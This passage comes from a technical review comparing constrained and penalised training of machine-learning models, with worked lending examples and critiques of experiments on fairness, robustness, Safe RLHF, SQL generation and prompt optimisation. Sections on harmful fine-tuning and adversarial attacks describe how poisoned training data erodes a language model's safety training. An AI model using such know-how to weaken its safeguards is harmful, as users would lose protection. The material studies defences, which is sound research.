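Boero and colleagues regard the higher loss on MBPP as unimportant because the predictions there were mostly still correct. The cap on confidence probably explains much of the higher loss. Without clipping, nearly every test case had a loss below 1.5, so the model almost always gave the true outcome a probability of at least 22%. The cap matters little to a user who needs only a yes or no, but it would matter more to a lender that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities, since the model would give lower probabilities of repayment to applicants who are almost sure to repay.

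A multiplier attached to a training case gives the lender no information about a new applicant. In *Learning Samples Importance*, Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026) therefore train a second network to compute the multiplier from the case. They prove that the resulting model is still nearly feasible and nearly optimal if the second network can approximate the optimal multipliers closely. However, their bound on violations covers only the average excess over the limit, so it is weaker than the original constraint.

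To see whether the multipliers carry over to new data, they compared the second network's outputs with multipliers computed separately for the same cases. Given one constraint that affected the solution and one that didn't, the network gave the higher value to the one that did 88% to 94% of the time on three tasks: recognising digits, running a power grid and predicting workflows. On a fourth task, making a language model forget certain facts, it did so 71% of the time. Rank correlations across all cases were only −0.05 to 0.32, so the network is better at flagging difficult cases than at ranking them. In the digits task, for example, it gave a high multiplier to a seven that looked like a one.

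The power-grid results also show a drawback of using the second network. The average violation was 2.70%, compared with 0.49% for separate multipliers, and the running cost was 3.63% below the reference optimum. The model most likely achieved this lower cost by breaking the limits, although Boero and colleagues call its performance competitive.

### A limit on how many responses get worse

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can undo a language model's safety training. Entesari and Fazlyab try to prevent this with a chance constraint. They take a set of prompts with safe responses and measure how much fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of each safe response. The constraint allows this drop to exceed 0.1 for at most 5% of the responses.

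For training, the study replaces the count of violations with max(0, 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1)), which is never below that count, and requires the function's average to be at most 0.05. The function simplifies to max(0, 10Δ), so the average drop, counting improvements as zero, must be at most 0.005. This implies the chance constraint because if more than 5% of the drops exceeded 0.1, the average would exceed 0.005. The study thus enforces a limit on most cases through a very strict limit on an average. That limit would reject a model whose log-probabilities all fell by 0.01, even though each drop is far below 0.1.

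At each training step, the method follows the ordinary gradient if that keeps the constraint under control, and otherwise makes the smallest correction that does. A formula gives the size of the correction, so nobody has to tune a weight. Computing the extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step.

Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks, and harmful examples made up half of the training data. They compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning and seven published defences. They then used a classifier to judge the responses to 700 new harmful prompts. The table shows some results for the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-4B, when the task was school mathematics. SafeGrad removes conflicts between the task's gradient and a safety gradient, and AsFT penalises movement away from a direction associated with safety.

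| Method | Responses judged harmful | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Chance-constrained | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Among the methods that kept harm near its starting level, the chance-constrained one learned the most mathematics, though its accuracy varied by about 11 percentage points between runs. On an easier task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, it kept harm at 34.0% and reached 95.7% accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 97.3% accuracy on that task, with harm at 54.6%.

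These results show that the method protects against poisoned data, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the chance constraint from that of the training method, because none of the seven defences puts an ordinary limit on the average drop. The main results also report harmful responses, not the share of examples that broke the 0.1 threshold. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied the share of examples allowed to break it from 1% to 20%, harmful responses stayed between 30% and 32%.

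A limit on deterioration also leaves the starting model's faults in place. In this study, Llama 3.1 gave harmful responses to 55.3% of the prompts before safety training and 78.6% after it. The chance-constrained versions gave harmful responses to between 77.6% and 79.4%, so they met the aim of getting no worse but are still unsafe.

### A limit on every prompt

Hounie and colleagues compare the kinds of constraint more directly. In their safety task, they start from a helpful but unsafe language model and minimise how far the new model departs from it on ordinary instructions. They require the probability of refusal to be above one level for every unsafe prompt and below another for every harmless prompt. Each training example has its own multiplier, and they use an augmented Lagrangian to cope with non-convexity. Their other tasks are deciding when to call a software tool and ranking search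 results with a preference for short passages.

For each task, they also trained models with a fixed penalty and with an average constraint. The table shows the average constraint loss over the worst 5% of test cases. The units differ between tasks.

| Task | Fixed penalty | Average constraint | Pointwise constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking passages | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Calling tools | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
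| Refusing unsafe prompts | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

In the ranking task, a heavier penalty or a tighter average limit improved typical cases but barely changed the worst ones. This is strong evidence that the kind of constraint matters, since the designer could not get the same result by being stricter about the average.

Pointwise training also reached a better objective than training with an average constraint in the ranking task (8.2 against 42, where lower is better) and the safety task (0.19 against 0.38). In the tool task, the difference was within the noise. Hounie and colleagues say the average constraint's single multiplier puts too much pressure on easy cases. But any model that meets a pointwise limit also meets the same limit on average, so the best average-constrained model can't have a worse objective on the training data than the best pointwise model. The average-constrained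 runs must have stopped short of their best solution or generalised less well to new data, and better training might narrow the gap.

In the safety task, the pointwise model refused 100% of the unsafe test prompts, while its score for following ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Models trained with average constraints or other methods lost 9% on that score to reach the same refusal rate. On a second set of prompts, a classifier judged 96% of the pointwise model's responses harmless, compared with 71% for a fixed penalty and 53% to 78% for average constraints. Hounie and colleagues also tried a relaxed version in which the penalty on slack grows with the square of the excess, so large violations are penalised more heavily than under clipping. The resulting model stayed closer to the original, but only 77% or 60% of its responses were judged harmless, depending on how heavily slack was penalised.

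### What a fresh test can certify

A model with a 100% refusal rate on a test may have a lower rate in use. Once the model is finished, testing it on a fresh sample bounds the difference much more tightly than uniform convergence does.

Hoeffding's inequality covers the mean of any score between 0 and 1. For N independent fresh cases, the probability that the true mean is above the sample mean by t or more is at most e^(−2Nt²). Setting this to 5% with t = 0.01 gives

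$$N=\frac{\log 20}{2\times 0.01^2}\approx 15{,}000.$$

Bounding the error in both directions takes about 18,400 samples. Even then, a sample mean of 0.005 certifies only that the true mean is below 0.015.

Hoeffding's inequality must hold even for scores that vary as much as possible, so its bound is loose for rare events. If the lender's model had a true flip rate of 1% or more, a test of 1,000 applicants would produce four or fewer flips less than 3% of the time. The test therefore certifies the 1% rule with 95% confidence only if it produces four or fewer flips.

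The calculation is simplest when testing finds no violations. A model with violation rate p passes all N tests with probability (1 − p)^N. This probability is below 5% when p is above roughly 3/N, so passing all N tests bounds the violation rate at about 3/N with 95% confidence.

| Fresh cases without a violation | Bound on the violation rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
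| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The bound never reaches zero, so testing can certify a chance constraint but not a pointwise one, unless someone can check every possible case or prove compliance from the model's structure. Training for a pointwise limit can still reduce the number of test cases needed to certify a weaker requirement, such as a limit on the mean. If 600 fresh users all suffer harm of at most 0.005, then at most about 0.5% of all users suffer more. Even if each of those users suffers the maximum harm, the mean is below 0.01. Showing this took 600 cases instead of thousands.

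The sample has to be fresh, meaning that nobody used it to train or choose the model. If the lender tests 20 models that all break the rule, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Limiting each test's error probability to 0.05/20 reduces that chance to at most 5%, and with Hoeffding's inequality it only doubles the sample needed, to about 30,000.

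### Holding data back during training

The lender can also use held-out data before the final test. A large network may meet the 1% flip-rate limit only on its training sample, with a rate of 0.9% there and 2% elsewhere. The multiplier then falls, because the measured rate is below the limit. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2019), Andrew Cotter and colleagues addressed this by training the model on one part of the data and adjusting the multipliers according to violations on the other. In the lender's case, the rate on the second part would be one percentage point over the limit, so the multiplier would keep rising.

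The second part of the data influences the model only through the multipliers. With three requirements there are only three multipliers, so the model can memorise little about individual applicants from that part. Cotter and colleagues could therefore bound the violations on new data in terms of the number of constraints, however complex the model was. The drawbacks are that the model has less data to learn from and that the guarantee is for a random mixture of models. The argument would also be much weaker for pointwise constraints, which have as many multipliers as cases.

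Philip Thomas and colleagues went further in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), where they proposed Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user of such an algorithm specifies the undesirable behaviour and the largest acceptable probability δ of returning a model that shows it. One common design has three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
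2. Use one part to find a candidate model that does well and looks likely to pass the test.
3. Use the other part to compute an upper bound on the undesirable behaviour that holds with probability 1 − δ. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "no solution found".

In one application, they predicted students' university grades from entrance exam scores while limiting the difference between the average errors for men and women.

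The guarantee comes entirely from the last step, however the candidate was trained. An algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would also satisfy the guarantee, so a useful algorithm must also return a model reasonably often. Suppose the lender's candidate has a true flip rate of 0.5%, half the limit. With 1,000 test applicants, it is allowed at most four flips and would fail more than half the time. Testing on 5,000 applicants raises the allowance to 38 flips, and the candidate would then pass about 99% of the time.

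Refusing to return a model is safe only if the lender has an acceptable alternative, such as keeping its present system. The lender also can't tell from a refusal whether the requirement is impossible, the training was poor or the test was too small.

### When the users change

All of these results assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the data. Suppose 1% of a model's users suffer harm of 1 and the rest suffer none, and the company then enters a market where such harmed users make up 10%. The mean harm rises from 0.01 to 0.1, although the model is the same. In general, if no kind of case becomes more than k times as common, the violation rate and the mean of any non-negative loss grow by at most a factor of k.

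A limit that holds in every case still holds after such changes. If no user suffers more than 0.2, no mixture of the same users can have a higher mean. This is perhaps the best argument for pointwise constraints, but it applies only to the limit, not to the evidence that the limit holds. A test of 3,000 cases that finds no violations is still consistent with a violation rate of 0.1%, which could become 1% if the violating cases were ten times as common after deployment. No guarantee of this kind covers cases that could not occur in the old data, such as applicants for a new type of loan.

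Some users also look for failures on purpose rather than choosing prompts at random. At a violation rate of 0.1%, even someone who tried 1,000 random prompts would have a 63% chance of finding a violation. Language models raise a further difficulty, because Entesari and Fazlyab's constraint measures the probability of stored safe responses, while users see the responses the model writes. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest applying the constraint to the model's own responses in future work.

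The lender's safest course is to draw a new sample from the new population and repeat the test. If it knows how much more common each kind of applicant has become, it can reweight the old sample instead. Weights of up to k increase the width of the scores' range from 1 to k, so Hoeffding's inequality requires k² times as many cases. To estimate a mean to within 0.01, the lender would need about 60,000 applicants for k = 2 and 1.5 million for k = 10.

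## Choosing the constraint and its level

A lender who uses a penalty must pick a weight, and one who uses a constraint must pick a level, so constrained learning may only replace one number to tune with another. Some of its founders concede part of this objection. In *Resilient Constrained Learning*, Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) write that both approaches express the compromise between accuracy and the requirements through parameters that someone must set, and that finding good values usually takes a computationally intensive search.

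### Is a level easier to choose than a weight?

Sometimes an external requirement fixes the constraint level, so the designer doesn't have to search for it. A regulator may set the 1% limit on flipped decisions, and a phone has a fixed amount of memory. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a model built to run on a device does not ship if it exceeds the memory or latency budget.

Even a lender that sets its own limit has an advantage over one that picks a weight. Unlike a weight of 4, a limit of "at most 1% of applicants" is something a manager, an applicant or a court can understand, and a test can show whether the model meets it.

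This reply fails where no threshold exists. Hounie and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that should recognise rotated objects. Designers know that some insensitivity to rotation is desirable, but how much depends on the images and on what the network can represent. The same problem arises with a cap on the error at each step of a forecast. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) notes that higher caps improve average accuracy but make the constraints matter less, while very low caps may leave no model that satisfies them all. Chamon and Ribeiro's robustness experiment also had no outside rule for setting its levels. In such cases people find levels by trial and error, much as they find regularisation weights.

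### Multipliers as prices

Constrained training does give the designer some help with the search, because its multipliers show, as in the earlier toy problem, how quickly the best loss falls as a limit is relaxed. Let P\*(c) be the best prediction loss that any model can reach at level c. When there is no duality gap and P\* is smooth, the multiplier is

$$\lambda^\star(c)=-\frac{dP^\star(c)}{dc},$$

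which can be read as the price of the requirement, in units of prediction loss.

The cosine example, where the prediction loss is cos x and sin x may not exceed c, can be used to check that the multiplier predicts how the best loss changes with the limit. The solution has sin x = c, so the best loss is √(1 − c²), and its slope is −c/√(1 − c²). At c = 0.5 the slope is −0.577, which matches the multiplier in magnitude. Relaxing the limit to 0.51 lowers the best loss by 0.0059, close to the predicted 0.0058. The prediction is less accurate for larger changes. Relaxing the limit to 1 lowers the loss by 0.866, three times the predicted amount.

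Because of the duality gap, the multiplier from ordinary dual ascent would be a wrong estimate of how fast a single model's loss falls as the limit is relaxed. The multiplier stays around 1, which is the rate for random mixtures of models, since the best mixture at level c has an average loss of 1 − c. The same problem arises for the lender with only two candidate models. Relaxing the limit from 1% doesn't improve the best single model until the limit reaches 3%, where the more accurate candidate becomes admissible. A lender relying on the multiplier of 0.909 would wrongly expect a limit of 2% to remove almost a percentage point of errors.

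Where the gap is small, a constraint's multiplier can help in choosing its level. Suppose the lender's multiplier is 0.2, with errors and flips both measured in percentage points. Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.9% would then raise the error rate by about 0.02 points, which the lender might accept. The multiplier does not determine whether avoiding one flipped decision is worth 0.2 extra errors. Its value also depends on the units, so comparing the multiplier on a flip rate with the multiplier on a forecast error in dollars is meaningless.

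### What the multipliers showed on the Adult data

Chamon and Ribeiro used multipliers this way in their income-prediction experiment on the Adult dataset. Reversing the recorded gender changed about 8% of an unconstrained network's predictions. When they constrained the predicted probabilities to stay nearly the same for every person after the reversal, 0.1% of predictions on the test set changed. A weaker constraint on the average change left 0.2% of predictions sensitive to gender.

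In this experiment, Chamon and Ribeiro capped the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, at 0.001. This level is not in natural units. For someone with a predicted probability of 50%, it allows a shift of about 2.2 percentage points. The shift changes the prediction only if the probability is already close to 50%, so they had to run the test to find out how many predictions would flip.

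The constraint applied to each person, so each person in the training set had a multiplier. Almost 96% of the multipliers were zero, so the constraint affected the solution through only about 4% of people. Among those with the largest multipliers, Chamon and Ribeiro found markedly more people who were married, were non-white, were born outside the United States or had a master's degree. They conclude that meeting the constraint also required overcoming other prejudices correlated with sexism.

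The multipliers alone do not support that conclusion. A large multiplier means that letting the model respond to gender for that person would have improved its predictions more than doing so for others. This could reflect past pay discrimination, but it could also arise because the network fits a small group badly or because gender and marital status are related in the data. Nor is a large multiplier evidence that the final model mistreats anyone, since it marks the people for whom the constraint most limits the model's response to gender. The sample is also small. Chamon and Ribeiro describe the group as the top 20% of training examples, but 96% of the multipliers are zero, so they presumably mean the top fifth of the nonzero ones, which is under 1% of the training set.

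Chamon and Ribeiro's results on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, show that a constraint's multiplier also depends on which other constraints are present. They first constrained the effect on predictions of changing a person's gender and of switching between each pair of four racial categories. The gender constraint had the largest multiplier. Switching between Caucasian and Hispanic changed 9% of the unconstrained network's predictions, but the multiplier for that constraint was zero because the other constraints already prevented those changes. When they added constraints on changing gender and race together, the new constraints had the largest multipliers.

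A multiplier of zero therefore means that the lender would gain nothing by slightly relaxing this one constraint while keeping the others. The requirement may still be needed. If someone enters the same constraint twice and the two multipliers must sum to 4, they could be 4 and 0 or 2 and 2. Dropping either copy changes nothing, but dropping both removes the requirement.

### When no model can comply

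Requirements can also conflict. Suppose x is the share of applicants a lender accepts, in tens of per cent, and the prediction loss is (x − 3)², so accepting 30% would be most accurate. One rule says that the lender may accept at most 10% (x ≤ 1), and another that it must accept at least 20% (x ≥ 2). The Lagrangian is

$$(x-3)^2+\lambda_1(x-1)+\lambda_2(2-x).$$

The two excesses, x − 1 and 2 − x, always add up to 1, so each round of dual ascent raises the sum of the multipliers by at least the step size. With a small step size, the model settles at x = 1.5 and breaks both rules by five percentage points, while both multipliers grow forever. Ramirez and colleagues recommend watching for such growth, since a multiplier that keeps growing often means its constraint cannot be satisfied.

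In this example, the multipliers eventually grow large enough to prove that no acceptance rate is compliant. At x = 1.5 the Lagrangian equals 2.25 plus half the sum of the multipliers. The minimum of the Lagrangian can never exceed the loss of a compliant model, and no acceptance rate between 0% and 100% has a loss above 49. Once the multipliers add up to 94, the minimum is above 49, which would be impossible if a compliant rate existed.

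For a neural network, the same argument works only if training reaches the true minimum, which is usually impossible to check. A multiplier may also keep rising because training is stuck, or because the level is barely attainable and the optimal multiplier is very large. The lender may want to loosen a limit in the second case too, since very large optimal multipliers mean that no model meets all the limits with much room to spare.

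### Letting the price set the level

Hounie and colleagues propose to loosen the limits automatically. They treat the original levels as nominal and allow each requirement loss to exceed its level by a relaxation uᵢ ≥ 0. The designer chooses a cost h(u) for relaxing, which is zero at u = 0 and grows as any limit is loosened. Writing P\*(u) for the best prediction loss under the relaxed limits, they look for a relaxation u\* that satisfies

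$$\nabla h(u^\star)\in-\partial P^\star(u^\star),$$

where ∂P\*(u\*) is the set of slopes of P\* at u\*. If P\* is smooth, the condition says that the marginal cost of loosening each limit equals its price. They call this a resilient equilibrium, after the ecological term for systems that adapt to disruption. Relaxing further would cost more than it gains in accuracy, and relaxing less would forgo a gain worth more than its cost.

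They prove that an equilibrium exists if P\* is convex, and that it is unique if h is strictly convex. It is also the solution of

$$\min_{f,\;u\ge 0}\;L(f)+h(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_i(f)\le c_i+u_i\ \text{ for every } i,$$

so the learner can find the relaxation while it trains the model. With the quadratic cost h(u) = (β/2)‖u‖², each relaxation equals its multiplier divided by β, as *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives in a recent application.

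In the earlier toy problem, with loss (x − 3)² and a limit of 1% on the flip rate x, relaxing the limit by u leaves the loss falling at a rate of 4 − 2u with further relaxation. Setting this rate equal to βu gives u = 4/(β + 2). When the applicants change and the loss becomes (x − 5)², the loss is more sensitive to the limit and the relaxation doubles.

| β | Flip rate with loss (x − 3)² | Flip rate with loss (x − 5)² |
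|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 3% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 2% |
| 38 | 1.1% | 1.2% |

The method also handles the lender with contradictory rules. With β = 10, the lender accepts about 16.4% of applicants, which is 6.4 points over the first limit and 3.6 points short of the second, and the multipliers stay finite.

The designer still has to choose β, which has no more natural a unit than a penalty weight. The whole approach is equivalent to a penalty method, as it was with clipped multipliers. With a quadratic cost, the learner minimises the prediction loss plus β/2 times the squared excess, which is the classical squared penalty. Hounie and colleagues rightly say that this differs from adding the requirement losses with fixed weights, which they show corresponds to a linear cost. They treat the violation that remains under the squared penalty as a desirable compromise. In practice, the designer can choose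 one number instead of a separate level for each requirement, which helps when there are many requirements and nobody knows which will be hard to meet.

Their experiments show that this compromise is attractive when there is no reason to insist on a particular constraint level. They trained digit classifiers on randomly rotated, shifted or rescaled images and capped the loss under each of several such transformations at 0.1, an arbitrary level. On the shifted images, accuracy was 94.6% without constraints, 93.7% with fixed constraints and 95.2% with the resilient version. The resilient version relaxed the constraints mostly for transformations that were not present in the data.

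In the other, more troubling experiment, several clients, each with its own data, trained a shared image classifier, and no client's loss was supposed to be much above the average. This was harder to achieve for clients with more examples of rare classes, so the method relaxed their limits most. Hounie and colleagues ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared those of equal rank. In one setting on images of clothing, accuracy with relaxed limits was higher at 92% of ranks, by at most 4.8 percentage points, but lower by as much as 23.3 points at others. They acknowledge that the method sacrifices outliers for the majority. If the requirement was meant to protect those clients, relaxing it where it is hardest to meet defeats its purpose. A lender bound by law to a 1% limit can't use the method to set that limit either, though it could use it to find out which of its voluntary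 limits most reduce the model's performance.

Penalising each relaxation of the limits fixes the earlier counterexample, in which sampling noise excluded the better of two models. That model breaks a limit on the sample only slightly, so the penalty for relaxing the limit is almost zero and the learner selects the model. Hounie and colleagues add a third candidate with half the best model's loss, which breaks a limit on the population by 0.5. Loosening the sample limits by too large a fixed amount would admit this candidate. With a quadratic penalty, the learner rejects it because the penalty for so large a violation outweighs its lower loss.

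The approach also assumes that P\* is convex. In the cosine example it isn't, and the benefit of loosening the limit further grows as the limit is loosened. With β = 8 the limit moves from 0.5 to about 0.59, but with β = 6 it moves to 1, which removes the requirement. In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro extend the approach to systems that learn by trial and error, where designers often can't identify suitable limits before training.

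### Constraints on the wrong quantity

Choosing the level well helps little if the constraint measures the wrong thing. Many requirements concern counts, such as the share of applicants a lender accepts from each of two groups, which training has to replace with a smooth stand-in. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg show in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020) that a model can satisfy the stand-in perfectly and still be very unfair by the original measure.

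One popular stand-in compares the groups' average scores instead of their acceptance rates. Suppose the lender accepts anyone with a score above zero, and each group has four applicants:

| | Scores | Average score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 0 | 75% |
| Group 2 | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0 | 25% |

The averages are equal, so the constraint holds exactly, but the acceptance rates differ by 50 percentage points. If the lender adds 2 to every score, the rates become 75% and 100%, and the averages are still equal. Lohaus and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every score never changes the value of this stand-in, although it can change who gets a loan.

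Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, trace much of the discrepancy to cases far from the decision boundary, like the applicants with scores of −3 and 3. They recommend bounded stand-ins, which limit the influence of any one case. A standard sigmoid, which squeezes every score into the range from 0 to 1, gives a difference of 12 points in this example, which is better than zero but far from 50. Multiplying the scores by 5 first gives 49, but a function that steep is nearly flat for most applicants, so their gradients are too small to help training much.

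Complex models make the problem worse. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers of varying complexity on 1,000 people from the Adult data, using the average-score constraint at different levels. A stricter level reduced the true difference between groups for simple classifiers but had no effect on it for complex ones, which can satisfy the constraint by greatly changing the scores of a few people.

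Another method puts an upper and a lower bound on the true difference and constrains both. On a small artificial dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier could satisfy the two constraints for any symmetric tolerance up to 1.13. Acceptance rates can't differ by more than 1, so any tolerance large enough to be satisfied guaranteed nothing. An infeasible problem therefore doesn't always mean that the requirement itself is impossible. Rahimi and colleagues note that, in general, no theory ensures that a model satisfying a convex stand-in also satisfies the original constraint.

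Lohaus and colleagues propose a remedy that complicates the case against penalties. They add a weighted convex stand-in for the difference in acceptance rates to the objective, train, measure the true difference, and adjust the weight by bisection. Under technical conditions, the true difference changes continuously with the weight, so if one weight favours the first group and another favours the second, some weight in between gives them equal acceptance rates. In tests on six datasets, the method reliably brought the difference close to zero, and only a constrained method by Cotter and colleagues matched it. The two constrained methods that relied on average scores often failed. Searching over penalty weights can therefore work better than constraining a stand-in, provided the search checks the true difference. Chamon and colleagues' algorithm avoids the worst of this problem by using the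 true count to update the multipliers.

Measuring the right count still doesn't ensure a good outcome. On the Adult data, every method that equalised acceptance rates did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Such a classifier is also insensitive to gender, but it is useless for predicting income. Chamon and Ribeiro caution that models learned under constraints are not necessarily safe or fair, because that depends on which constraints are chosen. A lender could meet its 1% limit on flipped decisions and still turn down most women, if it relied on other fields that differ between women and men.

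## What experiments show about constrained and penalised training

Most published experiments favour constrained training, but few researchers put as much effort into tuning the penalty they compare it with. Several also don't report whether the trained model meets its constraints on new data.

### Robust image classifiers

Chamon and colleagues ran an early test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 85.4% of the test images correctly. They then attacked it by changing each pixel by at most 1% of its range, searching for the changes most likely to cause an error, and its accuracy fell below 15%.

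The standard defence is adversarial training, which replaces the original images with attacked ones during training. It raised accuracy under attack up to fourfold but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Chamon and colleagues instead minimised the loss on unaltered images, subject to a limit on the loss on attacked ones. The resulting classifiers were far more robust than the ordinary network and more accurate on unaltered images than the adversarially trained ones.

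Constrained training took two to five times as many passes through the data as adversarial training, which took 300. The limits, 0.1 and 0.4, were chosen by trial and error to reach particular levels of accuracy under attack.

In one run, the multiplier rose above 200 early in training and finished between 0 and 0.5, whereas a fixed weight would have stayed the same throughout. However, Chamon and colleagues did not train a network with a weighted penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that a fixed weight would have led to a worse classifier.

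The path that training takes affects how robust the final network is. When Chamon and colleagues continued training the constrained network on unaltered images alone, it lost some robustness but stayed more robust than a network trained that way from the start. The large early multiplier had apparently led training towards a better group of solutions. Duality theory does not explain this benefit, because it assumes that training finds the global minimum wherever it starts. A penalty weight that starts high and falls on a schedule might give the same benefit. Chamon and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial training confined to the early stages can produce more robust models.

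The test attack used 50 steps and ten restarts, while the training attack used five steps and no restarts. The stronger test attack makes the robustness more convincing, but it doesn't show whether the model met the limit, which applied to the weaker training attack.

### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly adapt language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence keeps the language model close to the original.

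Josef Dai and colleagues introduced an influential constrained version in *Safe RLHF* (2024). They had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The language model was trained to maximise average reward subject to a limit on average cost, using a multiplier on the cost that changed during training. They also tried several fixed weights on the cost, and reported that the changing multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better. Trying several weights makes their comparison fairer than most later ones. However, the limit applies to the average cost, as estimated by a learned model.

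Duality theory suits this problem unusually well because a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and the average reward and average cost are both linear in those probabilities. Mixing two models' response probabilities also gives a valid set of probabilities, so the argument doesn't require splicing models together or assuming a distribution without atoms. If training could reach every possible set of response probabilities, and one of them were strictly feasible, the duality gap would be zero.

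The KL penalty also removes the problem of ties. Because it is strictly convex in the probabilities, the Lagrangian has only one best solution at the optimal multipliers, and that solution meets the limits. In this solution, the probability of each response is its probability under the original model times an exponential of its total weighted reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) describes "one-shot" methods that use this formula to find the multipliers first, then train the model with the multipliers as fixed weights.

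A real network can't represent every set of response probabilities, so the one-shot solution may be unattainable, as Li and colleagues note. The same limitation applies to the experiments that follow.

### Writing database queries

In *ConstrainedSQL*, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained language models to turn questions into SQL database queries. An earlier system, SQL-R1, used a hand-designed reward with several components. Chen and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 if the query returned the right result and 0 otherwise, and added five constraints that each had to hold for at least 95% of responses. For example, the response had to follow the required format and the query had to run.

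They trained on 5,000 questions and compared the share of correct results with SQL-R1's published figures and with their own reproduction of it.

| Model size and test set | SQL-R1, reproduced | SQL-R1, published | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, Spider (development) | 79.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| 3 billion, Spider (test) | 79.7% | 78.9% | 81.3% |
| 3 billion, BIRD | 51.3% | 54.6% | 55.0% |
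| 7 billion, Spider (development) | 83.3% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| 7 billion, Spider (test) | 83.2% | 86.1% | 86.7% |
| 7 billion, BIRD | 60.9% | 63.1% | 61.9% |

The constrained model did better than the published baseline in five of the six rows, but most of the gains are small compared with the differences between the two versions of SQL-R1, which reach 3.3 percentage points. The two methods also reward different things, so the comparison can't separate the effect of adaptive multipliers from that of a simpler reward. A better control would have been a sum of the same six terms with tuned weights.

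The results show that constrained training can produce accurate queries without a hand-designed reward. Chen and colleagues plotted the five constraint measures during training but did not report them for the test sets, so the results do not show whether the 95% requirements hold for new questions.

They prove that the duality gap is at most

$$(\beta+B+B\,\Lambda)\,\nu,$$

where β is the weight on the KL penalty, B bounds the size of the reward and constraint terms, and Λ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly stricter problem. The remaining term, ν, measures how closely the network can match any possible set of response probabilities. The proof also needs a model that meets every constraint with a margin above Bν. With yes-or-no measures B is 1, and even a perfect model exceeds a 95% requirement by only 0.05, so ν must be below 0.05. As with the earlier bounds, nobody can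 check this condition for a real network.

### Fixed weights that nobody tuned

Developers can also change a language model's behaviour through its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, used multipliers to search for good prompts. Their agents handled customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They set limits on transfers to human staff, tool calls beyond those in a reference solution, and prompt length.

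In each round, a second language model rewrote some of the prompts, using examples of failures and the current multipliers. The multipliers also determined which prompts went on to the next round. Dong and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 in all three domains, six combinations in all. CAPO met every limit in all six. Two methods that ranked prompts by a fixed weighted score each met every limit in one combination, and a method that searched for Pareto-optimal prompts met every limit in none.

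The fixed scores gave every requirement an untuned weight of 1. CAPO's result depended on the step size for its multipliers. For GPT-5-mini on the airline tasks, a step size of 4 brought excess tool calls down to 104.9% of the reference number, just within the limit of 105%. Step sizes of 0.5, 2 and 8 all gave about 128%, so CAPO missed the limit too at those settings.

The pass at 104.9% is also weak evidence of compliance. It comes from 20 test tasks and has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the true figure could easily be above the limit. A variant of CAPO that used the same kind of multipliers but a different method of choosing which prompts to rewrite met all the limits in only three of the six combinations.

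Compared with the original prompts, CAPO raised the share of completed tasks in four of the six combinations and left it unchanged in one. In the sixth, the share fell from 55% to 45%, a drop of two tasks out of 20, although the paper's summary reports no decline. Each round needed about as many evaluations as one of the fixed-score methods.

In a second experiment, Dong and colleagues compared adaptive prompts with agents whose parameters they trained under fixed penalties. They tried two sets of penalty weights, and for the adaptive method they also trained the model that rewrites the prompts.

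| Method | Domains where the 8-billion-parameter agent met all limits | Domains where the 32-billion-parameter agent did | Tasks completed by the larger agent (airline, retail, telecoms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, lower weights | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 15%, 30%, 17.5% |
| Fixed penalty, higher weights | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0%, 12.5%, 2.5% |
| Adaptive, one rewrite | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 20%, 45%, 17.5% |
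| Adaptive, two rewrites | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 25%, 37.5%, 30% |

This is better evidence against fixed weights. Both sets worked on the larger agent and failed in most domains on the smaller one, as one would expect if the right weight depends on the model. The higher weights also show that too large a penalty can make an agent useless. But fixed penalties met every limit on the larger agent, and only two sets of weights were tried, compared with the 20 that Ramirez and colleagues tried in their 70% experiment.

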